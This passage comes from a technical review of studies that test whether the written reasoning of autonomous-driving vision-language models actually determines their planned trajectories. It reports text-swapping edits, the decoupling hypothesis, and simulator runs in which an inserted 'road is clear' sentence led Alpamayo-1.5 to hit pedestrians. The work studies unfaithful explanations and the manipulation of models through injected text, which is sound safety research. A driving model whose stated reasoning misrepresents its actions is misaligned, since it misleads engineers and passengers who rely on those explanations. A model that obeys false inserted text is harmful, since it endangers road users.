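| Alpamayo 2 Super | 4 August 2026 | 32 + 2.3 billion | about 3.7 million | yes |

The reference page gives 3 million traces for Alpamayo 1 as well, but 700,000 is more likely to be right because it appears on the model's card and matches the dataset size in the paper.

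If Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 differ in how strongly the path responds to the text, the cause could be something other than reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues compare the two to find the effect of reinforcement learning, and describe them as differing only in post-training. But according to the model cards, Alpamayo 1.5 is also built on a different language model and has roughly four times as many reasoning traces, and its training data include public driving datasets that the card for Alpamayo 1 doesn't list.

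NVIDIA's own figures don't settle the matter either. In *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*, NVIDIA credits reinforcement learning with particular improvements in Alpamayo 1.5, which the model card lists as 45% for reasoning quality and 37% for agreement. But those percentages match the paper's results for a model with half a billion parameters, one twentieth the size of Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA also left a drafting note on the published card to update the number once there is one for the 10-billion-parameter model.

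Developers can also continue the training themselves, using NVIDIA's recipe for reinforcement learning on Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. Its sample reward adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions, leaving the road and straying from a reference path. The reward has no term for the text, so training with it as written could improve the driving while the sentences become less accurate. The recipe doesn't specify whether training updates the language model, the expert or both.

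Alpamayo 2 Super has the same basic design as its predecessors, with text generated before the path, but it can also label other recordings, where the path comes first. When labeling, it receives the car's future trajectory by default and writes an explanation to fit. If a recording lacks that trajectory, NVIDIA's sample code has the model predict one and then explain it as though the car had driven it. Only text written before a path might influence it, but the same weights produce both kinds of text and the wording may be identical, so anyone who stores the text needs to record which procedure produced it.

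The model can also output meta-actions, and NVIDIA suggests checking whether they agree with the trajectory's geometry. In the sample code, however, a text-only call generates the meta-actions and a separate call samples the trajectory. The trajectory is not computed from those meta-actions, so any match between the two can only come from the calls' shared inputs and weights.

These large models are not meant to run in cars. NVIDIA describes them as teachers for smaller models, which developers train to imitate the teacher's outputs or internal features and then run on in-car hardware. A small model that imitates outputs learns from sentences paired with paths. Unless its training data also show what the teacher does when someone changes the sentence, it can reproduce every pair without learning whatever connection the teacher had between sentence and path.

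## Driving with and without the reasoning step

NVIDIA, Waymo and researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore have each compared driving models trained with and without reasoning. NVIDIA and Waymo found that reasoning reduces trajectory error, while the Singapore group found almost no difference. Neither result shows whether the text causes the trajectory, because the text can influence the trajectory without making it more accurate, and a model trained with reasoning can drive better even if its trajectory doesn't depend on the text.

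### Alpamayo-R1's gains

For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA fine-tuned three copies of a pre-trained model on the Chain of Causation clips. The first learned to output only a trajectory, the second to output meta-actions as well, and the third to write a reasoning trace before the trajectory. The table gives minADE over six seconds, in metres.

| Test clips | Parameters | Trajectory only | With meta-actions | With reasoning |
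|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| Nominal, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Nominal, no route | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Nominal, no route | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

Reasoning lowered the error by nearly 13% on hard clips and by about 5% on nominal ones with the route given. This fits NVIDIA's claim that reasoning helps most in rare situations. But on the hard clips, meta-actions alone produced about half of the improvement. For the larger model without a route, they produced nearly three quarters. Much of the benefit may therefore come from naming the manoeuvre, without stating its cause.

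Reasoning could also lower minADE just by making the six samples more varied, because the metric counts only the best one. This could happen even if the model is no better at choosing between them.

In the 75 simulated scenarios, where neither model received a route, off-road events fell from 17.0 ± 3.0% to 11.0 ± 2.0%, a difference of four or five scenarios. If the ranges are standard errors, the six-point difference has an uncertainty of about 3.6 points, so it is suggestive at best. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4.0 ± 3.0% to 3.0 ± 2.0%, a difference of less than one scenario. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 ± 0.04 to 0.50 ± 0.08 kilometres, but when rear-end encounters are ignored, it barely changed, from 0.86 ± 0.11 to 0.87 ± 0.18. The simulation gives some evidence that the reasoning model stays on the road more often, but little that it avoids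 other vehicles better.

### Two benefits in one number

NVIDIA's comparison changes two things at once. The reasoning model learned from extra text during training, and it also writes text while driving. Let $J$ be a driving score. Its first index is 1 if training included reasoning, and its second is 1 if the model writes reasoning when it drives. Then

$$J_{11} - J_{00} = \underbrace{(J_{10} - J_{00})}_{\text{training benefit}} + \underbrace{(J_{11} - J_{10})}_{\text{run-time benefit}}.$$

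Suppose a model trained only on trajectories passes 80 out of 100 trucks cleanly, and a model also trained on reasoning passes 90. If the second model still passes 90 when it generates no reasoning, the whole gain comes from training on the reasoning. This is quite plausible, because a recorded path shows that the driver moved right, while a reasoning label adds that a truck was the reason, which helps the network learn what to look for in the images.

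The figures above give $J_{11}$ and $J_{00}$ but not $J_{10}$, so they cannot separate the two benefits. Even a run-time benefit would not prove that the wording mattered, because a model that writes 40 extra tokens also does more computation before it acts.

### EMMA's rationale, part by part

Hwang and colleagues measured how much each part of EMMA's rationale improved planning on an internal Waymo dataset of 24 million scenarios. The scene description made no difference (0.0%). Naming the critical objects improved planning by 1.5%, and stating the meta-decision improved it by 3.0%. Together they improved it by 5.7%, more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because a decision to brake is more useful alongside the coordinates of the object to brake for. Adding a description of the objects' behaviour brought the total to 6.7%.

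Hwang and colleagues keep the scene description because they consider it good for explainability. A passenger could therefore read an accurate description of the weather, the road and the parked cars, even though generating it does not measurably improve the planning.

Reasoning helped much more when the model had extra pre-training. On another Waymo benchmark, reasoning reduced EMMA's error at five seconds from 0.681 to 0.664 metres, or 2.5%. For a version that Waymo had pre-trained on its large internal dataset, it reduced the error from 0.610 to 0.543 metres, or 11%. At one second, the error fell by only two or three millimetres in both cases, as one would expect if ego history nearly determines the start of the path.

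Since EMMA planned about equally well when it wrote the rationale after the trajectory, most of its gain looks like a training benefit.

### DriveMind's comparison

Song and colleagues built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 samples, to find out which inputs a driving model relies on. The samples come from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs published by the company Motional, and cover 61 types of scenario. Each sample contains images taken by eight cameras at a single moment and a block of text that Song and colleagues call the priors. The priors give the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the previous three seconds, and the next point on its route.

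GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample. It received the recorded positions of nearby objects, the lanes, the state of the traffic lights and the path the human driver later took, along with an instruction not to reveal that it had information about the future. The resulting text covers lanes, lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, and ends with a driving decision. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and sent back only two.

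The priors alone can be enough to predict much of the path. In one published sample, the car's sideways speed falls from 1.27 to 0.10 metres per second to the right over three seconds. If that trend continued, the car would be about 1.5 metres to the left after another three seconds, and the human driver ended up 1.9 metres to the left. A model could predict most of this gentle left curve from a few numbers, without using the images or generating any text.

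Song and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with seven billion parameters, each with different information removed. They tested the copies on 2,800 nuPlan scenarios. The closed-loop score is

$$S = 100 \cdot S_{\text{gate}} \cdot \frac{5 S_{\text{direction}} + 5 S_{\text{TTC}} + 4 S_{\text{speed}} + 5 S_{\text{progress}} + 2 S_{\text{comfort}}}{21}.$$

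The gate drops to zero if the car hits another road user through its own fault, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. The other terms cover driving with the traffic, time to collision (TTC), the speed limit, progress along the route and comfort. These are the scores at the three-second horizon:

| Images | Reasoning | Priors | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
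| yes | yes | all | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| yes | no | all | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| no | no | all | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| yes | yes | no history | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| yes | yes | route only | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| yes | yes | none | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Reasoning made no visible difference to the score. The collision rate was slightly lower with reasoning, but the difference, roughly 60 scenarios against 71, could easily be chance. A model without any camera images drove as well as one that had both images and reasoning. The pattern was similar for LLaVA-1.6, another general vision-language model, which scored 91.32 with both images and reasoning and 92.87 with neither. In difficult scenes, which included turns, lane changes and crowded roads, Qwen also did about as well without either, averaging 88.84 compared with 88.56 with both.

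Song and colleagues interpret the large drop without priors as evidence that the model takes a shortcut, extrapolating the car's motion and ignoring the road. The blind model's score supports this interpretation. The drop is weaker evidence, because a single set of still images doesn't show how fast the car is moving or where it is supposed to go, and any driver would do worse without that information.

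The grid also lacks a copy of Qwen with images but neither reasoning nor priors. The fall from 92.38 to 79.19 therefore measures the value of the priors, and it remains open whether reasoning would help a model that must rely on images. With the priors, reasoning could add little because extrapolation alone already scored over 92.

### Reinforcement learning and a swapped decision

A weakness of supervised fine-tuning might have explained the missing effect, so Song and colleagues also trained models with GRPO on 1,000 further samples, rewarding accurate positions, accurate velocities and the correct output format. The fine-tuned reasoning model's score fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74. GRPO alone raised the original Qwen model's score from 36.99 to 84.51. Without priors, the model reached only 55.44 with the same training.

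Song and colleagues describe this last model as far worse than untrained Qwen. That is true of its open-loop score (27.84 against 31.50), but its closed-loop score was higher than Qwen's. These runs show that rewarding good paths does not by itself make a model depend on its reasoning. They don't test whether rewarding agreement between the text and the path would, because the reward had no term for it.

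Another variant received extra reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered. It learned to mention over 70% of them on average, but its trajectories remained about as sensitive to errors in the priors. Describing the scene better evidently did not make the model base its path on the description.

In the most direct test, Song and colleagues let the fine-tuned reasoning model write its text, then replaced the final driving decision with an incompatible one from a different scenario before the model generated the trajectory. The closed-loop score barely changed, from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the camera images with those of a contradictory scene gave a score of 92.27.

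Manalu and colleagues write that Song and colleagues compared training conditions and did not edit the reasoning of a fixed model. That is true of most of the study, but in this test Song and colleagues replaced the model's text while keeping the scene the same. If the model had followed the swapped decisions, the car would often have turned or stopped in the wrong place, and the closed-loop score should have fallen sharply.

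Still, a score can miss changes in the planned path, and the open-loop score, which stayed at about 92.4, is especially coarse. The model loses points for position only if a plan's average or final error exceeds eight metres, or if too many plans miss the human path by a wide margin, set at six metres for the three-second horizon. A car that steered two metres to the wrong side of the truck could get full marks. The result makes it unlikely that this model's driving follows its stated decision, but smaller effects of the text could go undetected.

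### Attention and a falsified history

Song and colleagues also measured the attention of the GRPO-trained reasoning model while it generates the trajectory. In the final layer, 27.0% went to the priors, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. The rest went to other text. While the model was generating the reasoning, the images received 11.5%. They conclude that the reasoning is based on the images to some extent, but that the planning is almost entirely disconnected from both the images and the reasoning.

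The attention figures for the images fit that conclusion better than the figures for the reasoning do. The reasoning's 19.4% share is not negligible, and in the middle layers it received more attention than the priors (21.1% against 17.9%). But attention can't establish or rule out causal influence, so the result of swapping the decision is better evidence.

To test the priors, Song and colleagues added a false sideways velocity, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the car's speed. With $p_i$ and $\tilde{p}_i$ for the end points of the path before and after the change, $v_i$ for the speed and $T$ for the planning horizon, they calculated

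$$\text{RID} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert p_i - \tilde{p}_i \rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}.$$

The relative intervention degree (RID) is 0 if the false velocity does not move the end point and 1 if the end point shifts exactly as far as that velocity would carry the car. For a car at 10 metres per second, $\delta = 0.1$ adds a sideways drift of 1 metre per second, or 3 metres over three seconds. In 300 scenarios at $\delta = 0.1$, the average RID was 2.17, so the end points shifted about twice as far as the false velocity would carry the car. The average shift was 5.89 metres. Even at $\delta = 0.02$, the RID was 1.00. GPT-4o, a much larger model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, had an RID of 1.35 at $\delta = 0.1$.

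In a variant of this test, Song and colleagues did not change the current velocity but mirrored the sideways part of the car's history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides. In every sample they inspected by hand, the text still correctly justified the original direction while the path went the other way. In another case, with the false velocity, the text stated that the car should remain stopped for a red light and pedestrians, but the trajectory moved it sideways.

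This is clear evidence against full mediation, because the priors changed the path without a matching change in the text. It is less informative about content dependence, because a model can respond to both its history and its text, and a strong false signal in one may outweigh the other. A car also cannot normally slide sideways at a tenth of its speed, so the false velocities are outside the training data and may cause erratic behaviour.

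From these results, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that current training leads models to plan mostly from the priors and that their reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator". For the models they trained, the evidence that planning relies on the priors is strong. The evidence for the claim about reasoning comes mainly from the swapped decision. The similar scores with and without reasoning are weaker evidence, because they would also be expected if the text influenced the path but could not improve the benchmark score.

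### Why the results differ

The time horizon explains only part of the difference. NVIDIA measured error over six seconds and Waymo over up to five, while DriveMind's models planned three seconds ahead. On Alpamayo's hard clips, reasoning reduced the error by 12.6 centimetres at six seconds but by only 2.5 centimetres, or 8%, at three. A similar proportional gain would have reduced DriveMind's average error from 0.33 to about 0.30 metres, but it stayed at 0.33.

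DriveMind's use of text for ego history also can't explain why its result differs from EMMA's, because EMMA receives its past positions as plain text too and still improved with a rationale. Text history does make extrapolation easy, since the model can continue a list of numbers in nearly the same format.

The choice of moments probably matters more. Alpamayo's labels mostly apply just before a manoeuvre begins, while DriveMind includes many moments when the manoeuvre is already under way. Another 27% of DriveMind's samples are simple ones, such as being stopped in traffic. Its difficult scenes include turns, but the priors give the next point on the route, which often reveals the direction of the turn.

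The texts also differ in content. Alpamayo's traces give one decision and its cause, while most of a DriveMind trace describes lanes, weather and surrounding objects. EMMA's results suggest that general scene description does little to improve planning.

Finally, DriveMind used only 50,000 training samples, compared with Alpamayo's 700,000 labelled segments and Waymo's 24 million scenarios. EMMA's gain grew from 2.5% to 11% with more pre-training, so a model may not learn to use its reasoning from a small dataset. Training DriveMind's grid of models on Alpamayo's clips would help separate these explanations.

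### When the benefit comes from training

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested the training benefit more directly in robotics, in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They considered three reasons why a robot arm might perform better when its model learns to reason. Learning to write about objects and subtasks could improve the model's internal representations. Having the text available could make it easier to learn which action fits which situation. Or the extra tokens could allow more computation. They devised training recipes to separate these explanations and tested the recipes on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks.

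| Recipe | Text when the robot acts | Result on LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | yes | 90.8% success |
| Reasoning left out of some training examples | no | 89.4% success |
| Learn reasoning first, then actions | no | +5.4% over no reasoning |
| Read reasoning in training, never learn to write it | no | +2.9% |
| Learn reasoning and actions from separate examples | no | +1.9% |
| Meaningless extra tokens instead of reasoning | no | −3.8% |

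A robot that generated no text at run time performed almost as well as one that reasoned before every action, and it acted about three times as fast. Adding meaningless tokens made performance worse, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps mainly by adding computation, at least in a model of about one billion parameters.

The recipe in the table's second row, which trains the model both to write the reasoning and to predict actions from it, did better than recipes that included only one of these, which suggests that both matter during training. The training text can therefore influence every later action through the network's weights, even though the robot generates no text when it acts. An engineer could not find that influence by reading a trace from the moment of the action.

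But the result did not fully hold on real robots. In more varied tasks based on BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, full reasoning performed best. Switching off the text made the robot more likely to pick up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that LIBERO-90's tasks are so similar that the model can memorise the reasoning, while varied tasks require it to reason at run time. If the same is true of driving, a car may need no text on a familiar road but benefit from it at an unusual obstruction.

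Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether reasoning at run time improves driving in rare scenes such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. They hid the reasoning from the trajectory generators of Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, and stopped AutoVLA from writing any. Their score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a comfortable path like the expert's. Without reasoning, the score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2, and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA. OneVL, which plans from internal reasoning tokens rather than its written text, fell from 3.91 to 3.85 without those tokens.

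These changes are small, and most are the opposite of what a run-time benefit would produce. Yet both Alpamayo models and OneVL outscored three driving models without reasoning, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52. The text the Alpamayo models write at run time does not seem to explain their better performance in rare scenes. A training benefit could explain it, but these models also differ from the others in size and training data. The test was also open-loop.

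If generating text at run time does improve driving, a further control can test whether the content of the text caused the improvement. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a vision-language model lists facts about the scene, such as the state of a traffic light, for a separate planner that chooses among candidate paths. The study compares these facts with shuffled facts from other scenes, and with a control that changes the path in the same frames without using any facts. If the shuffled facts help as much as the true ones, the improvement did not come from the content of the facts.

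Average scores can also hide the text's influence on the path. If adding the text moves the path closer to the human driver's in half the scenes and further away in the other half, the average may stay the same even though every path has changed. Detecting this requires comparing the two paths within each scene, as researchers do when they edit a released model's text and measure how far its trajectory moves.

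## Changing the text and measuring the trajectory

Manalu and colleagues changed the text that a model had written for a scene, had the model compute a new trajectory from the changed text and the same images, and measured how many metres the trajectory moved. Song and colleagues also swapped a model's stated decision, but they compared driving scores, which can stay the same even if the car passes the truck on the other side.

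They tested four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA now calls Alpamayo 1. AutoVLA and ORION ran on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of driving questions and answers built on nuScenes. The Alpamayo models ran on 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of real drives, which supplies the inputs they expect. AutoVLA ran on those events too.

### Five edits and a control

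For the truck sentence, "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", the five edits would look like this:

| Edit | What takes the sentence's place |
|---|---|
| Delete | nothing |
| Filler | full stops and line breaks, to the same number of tokens |
| Mistake | "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" |
| Negate | a template: the path is clear, so carry on at the current speed |
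| Swap | a decision from another scene, such as accelerating to follow a lead vehicle |

Deleting the text or filling its place with full stops tests whether the path depends on having any text there. The other three edits test whether the path depends on which decision the text states. A small language model wrote the rewrites for the "mistake" edit. A model from a different family labelled the speed and steering decisions so that the researchers could check whether a rewrite had changed the decision.

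A network may also react to new wording that means the same thing. Manalu and colleagues therefore paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect. If $d_T(s)$ is the distance between the path after edit $T$ and the path from the model's own text in scene $s$, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s).$$

If a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 metres and a rewritten decision moves it by 0.5 metres, the effect is the difference, 0.3 metres. The researchers used the same random seed before and after each edit and averaged over three seeds.

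The subtraction can hide a real effect because distances have no direction. Suppose paraphrases move the path 0.3 metres left or right at random, while rewritten decisions always move it 0.3 metres toward the newly stated side. The difference is zero even though the path follows the text. A result near zero therefore does not rule out that the text affects the path.

For scale, Manalu and colleagues also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives average effects in metres of ADE.

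| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

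### How large is 0.639 metres?

The bottom row shows the largest effect of a changed meaning. A rewritten decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path 0.639 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is 19.5% of the 3.28 metres that blanking the cameras moved it. At the end of the path, the difference was 2.09 metres, or 23% of the 9.26 metres from blanking the cameras.

This doesn't mean that the text determines a fifth of the driving. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the traffic and the truck all at once, so it might change the path more than the text edits would even if the car followed every changed decision. In the slow approach to the truck worked out in the first section, dropping the nudge changed ADE by 0.7 metres and steering to the wrong side changed it by 1.4, so an average of 0.64 is not small by comparison. However, some of the edits change speed, which can move a path by several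 metres. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, but it is hard to say how weak because they did not measure how far the path would have moved if the car had followed every changed decision.

For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the text moved the path no further than rewording it, while all three changes of meaning moved it about half a metre or more. Deletion alone would therefore have suggested that the model ignores its text. The results would make sense if the images usually lead to the same manoeuvre as the text, so that deleting the text changes little but naming a different manoeuvre changes the path. This explanation also fits the finding of Wagner and colleagues that hiding the text from this model barely changed its score.

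AutoVLA and ORION show nearly the reverse. Averaged over both models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect equal to 15.65% of the camera response, while changing its meaning had an effect equal to 3.26%. The pattern held on both datasets. AutoVLA learned to produce its actions after either a reasoning trace or a fixed phrase, so an empty slot is unfamiliar and may simply disrupt it. Alpamayo-R1 is harder to classify because it responded clearly to the rewritten decision but hardly to the swapped or negated one. If its path depended on the decision, all three changes should have affected it.

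The models' results are not directly comparable because Manalu and colleagues replaced different parts of each model's text. They replaced Alpamayo's whole sentence, but only the action rationale in AutoVLA's longer text and only the justification after the recommended action in ORION's. ORION's path could therefore have followed the unchanged recommendation and been unaffected by the new justification.

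### ORION speeds up for a pedestrian

*VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), closes that gap by replacing all three answers that ORION writes before planning. The researchers tested ORION and both Alpamayo models on empty roads in the driving simulator CARLA and recorded whether the planned path became shorter or longer. As a check, they fed each model its own text back through the same procedure. The Alpamayo paths did not change, and ORION's changed by less than two millimetres.

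ORION reacted to the changed text in ways that made no sense for driving. When the text said that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and the car should stop, the planned three-second path became 0.19 metres longer on average. Text mentioning a red light lengthened it by 0.22 metres. When the pedestrian text was used at every step, the car drove the route at 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5.

When the researchers took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it elsewhere on the route, it shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" to the same length shortened it by 0.85 metres, and repeating it 150 times in each answer shortened it by 3.7 metres. So different tokens produce different paths, but ORION's path does not depend on what the text means. *ORION* (2025), the paper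 that introduced the model, presents example drives in which the trajectory follows "the reasoning instruction" as a demonstration of interpretability. The text and paths may well match in those examples, but given the results of these edits, the match is not evidence that the text caused the path.

Alpamayo-1.5's path changed in the direction the text implied. A text about a stationary car blocking the lane shortened its two-second path by 0.39 metres, one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Alpamayo-R1's path changed in the same directions, but by less.

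These small shifts can add up because a car replans many times a second, and each new plan starts from the speed the last one produced. With the stationary-car text inserted at every step, Alpamayo-1.5 covered 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than with its own text. On another empty road, the model kept writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four runs. With the clear-road text, it finished all four. Small open-loop distances like those in the table above can therefore understate how much a persistent sentence affects a drive.

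### Agreement gives a different ranking

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited texts matched the trajectories. Using only the scenes in which the text mentioned left or right, they looked at which side of the car's starting line the trajectory ended on.

| Model and data | Path ends on the stated side | Average effect of changed meaning, as a share of the camera response |
|---|---|---|
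| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 3% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 5% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 17% |

The right-hand column averages the swap, mistake and negate edits. The model whose text best matches its path responds least to a change in that text, and the model that responds most has a match rate no better than a coin toss. (ORION named a side too rarely for a result.)

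AutoVLA's row is consistent with a common cause for the text and the path. Its typical end points for "left" and "right" are seven metres apart, which suggests turns or lane changes more than nudges. Its prompt includes a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. On DriveLM, inserting another scene's decision moved the path by only about a centimetre.

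Nguyen and colleagues found a similar split for speed. They compared the stated intention to accelerate, hold speed or slow down with the car's next target speed. ORION's text and action were compatible in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo-1.5, compatibility fell to 13% between ten and twenty metres from a car blocking the lane, but this was because its own car had braked early and was already crawling while the text still called for braking.

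### A bend can hide a nudge

Alpamayo's results on left and right may also arise without any real contradiction between text and action, because the side on which a path ends depends on the road as well as the manoeuvre. A car at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. On a bend with radius $R$, following the lane for a distance $s$ moves the car sideways by about $s^2 / 2R$. For a radius of one kilometre, which a driver would hardly notice, that is 64² / 2000, or about two metres. If the car nudges one metre to the left on a road that bends this gently to the right, its path still ends to the right of its initial line of travel, and the measure counts a contradiction. A car that nudges around the truck and returns to the middle of its lane within six seconds may also end with no sideways shift.

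*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a case in which the path matched the text when measured from the centre of the lane, but not when measured from the car's initial heading. Alpamayo-1.5's text described a nudge left around a trash bin, and the car's path went from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the lane curved right, the same path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading.

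Human annotators reviewed 150 of the model's texts with their trajectories and judged 100 of the texts to be true to the scene, safe and coherent. They decided that 74 of the 100 corresponding trajectories carried out the stated manoeuvre. A language model wrongly rejected 15 of those 74 when it received only the raw coordinates, and four when it also received positions relative to the lane.

So 46% is probably too low, but 74% is not the corrected figure, because Yu and colleagues left out the unreliable texts, including 26 of the 42 about changing lanes, and counted decisions such as keeping a distance, which a trajectory can satisfy without steering. The 26 mismatches they found were not just measurement artifacts, since seven of those trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

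One result from Manalu and colleagues is harder to explain by bends. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median end points for "left" and "right" differ by only a centimetre. Bends in both directions should roughly cancel out over many scenes, but they need not cancel exactly. If bends spread the end points by about ten metres, the difference between two medians of about 78 scenes each is uncertain by around two metres, as much as two opposite one-metre shifts would produce.

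AutoVLA and ORION both seem to match their text without depending on its meaning, so we can be fairly confident that a model can do this. The evidence for the opposite case, a model that depends on its text but often fails to match it, comes from Alpamayo-1.5, and much of that model's apparent mismatch may come from the measures. The edit results don't have this problem because they compare two paths on the same road, with the same bend. Reporting the signed sideways shift between those paths would show directly whether "left" moves the car left.

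### Removing the object named in the text

In their other experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the images and let the model write a new text. They erased the object that the original text gave as the reason for the manoeuvre, such as the truck, from every frame and camera in which it appeared. Erasing only the truck itself could leave its shadow or the glare of its tail lights on the road, so they chose an image-editing model that removes those too. Five people rated its edits 4.61 out of 5 on average, and the researchers discarded scenes with visible traces. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

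None of the new texts referred to the erased object as if it were still present. This is good evidence that the models' stated reasons depend on the images. The new trajectories did not always match the new texts, as in the truck case from the first section. Manalu and colleagues do not report the number of such mismatches, so we can't tell whether they are rare.

When the text and the trajectory do change together, erasing the truck could have caused both changes. The same problem affects a result that Yu and colleagues cite from other researchers, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its trajectory moved 5.3 times as far when the text changed as when it didn't. A disturbance large enough to change the text is also more likely to change the trajectory directly.

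### CausalDriveBench and its one-scene probe

Chembu and colleagues conclude from *CausalDriveBench* that language and planning are decoupled. The correlation of −0.1 between accuracy on the benchmark's 7,285 causal questions and trajectory error is weak support for this, because with only thirteen models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48.

The benchmark also has 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, such as the same junction with a red light, which provide a closer test of the path. The prompt described the change, the images stayed the same, and the model was asked for a new trajectory. ORION returned practically the same path in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in 34%. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8% of cases. The highest rate was 48.7%, for a small model called WiseAD.

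They then ran a probe that seems to contradict the edit experiments. In a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, they replaced the text with five others, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same under all five, even after they masked the images, the ego history or both. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to respond to the texts once the researchers masked the images. They conclude that Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory generator never reads the text.

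One scene is weak evidence for that conclusion. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes every layer of Alpamayo's action expert as attending to the language model's full cache, which includes the text, so the expert at least has access to it. Manalu and colleagues found an effect over 349 events with three kinds of edit, and Nguyen and colleagues found one in the expected direction on two roads. A null result in one scene is compatible with both findings. If the trajectory moved by 1.9 metres in a third of the scenes and not at all in the rest, the average would still be about 0.64 metres, and a scene in which the car is already accelerating through a green light would probably be among those with no change.

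The other studies don't explain why the path didn't respond to changes in the text even when the model had neither images nor ego history. Under those conditions, a generator that uses its text at all should have changed the path at least somewhat. The new text may never have reached the expert, for example because the cache still held the old text. Or the inputs may have been so unlike the training data that the model stopped working properly. Running the probe on a few hundred scenes, and confirming that the cache changes with the text, would settle the question. Until then, the larger studies deserve more weight.

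### Should a car believe a false sentence?

All these edits can make the text contradict the camera images, which makes an unchanged trajectory hard to interpret. If the cameras show a truck on the left and the text reads "nudge left", a good driver should not nudge left. A model that keeps its path might be ignoring the text, or it might be using the text but giving more weight to the images. The second kind of model is also unfaithful by Foutter and colleagues' definition, which does not allow the images to override the stated decision, even though most people would prefer to ride in a car driven by that model.

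The same edit can have almost no effect on the trajectory in one scene and reverse it in another, even if the trajectory generator gives the text the same weight in both. Suppose the generator has learned from its training data to multiply the odds of a manoeuvre by 20 when the text names it. If the odds from the images alone are 1,000 to 1 for passing on the right, the sentence "nudge left" cuts them to 50 to 1, and the car still goes right 98% of the time. If they are only 2 to 1 for the right, the same sentence changes them to 10 to 1 for the left.

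Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. With its own text, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. The images can evidently override the text, but only when the obstacle is large or obvious. The simulator's images also look unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably reduces their influence, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effects as an upper limit.

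The 19.5% figure may therefore understate how much Alpamayo-1.5 relies on its text when the scene is ambiguous, or it may be about right. The edits alone aren't enough to tell which.

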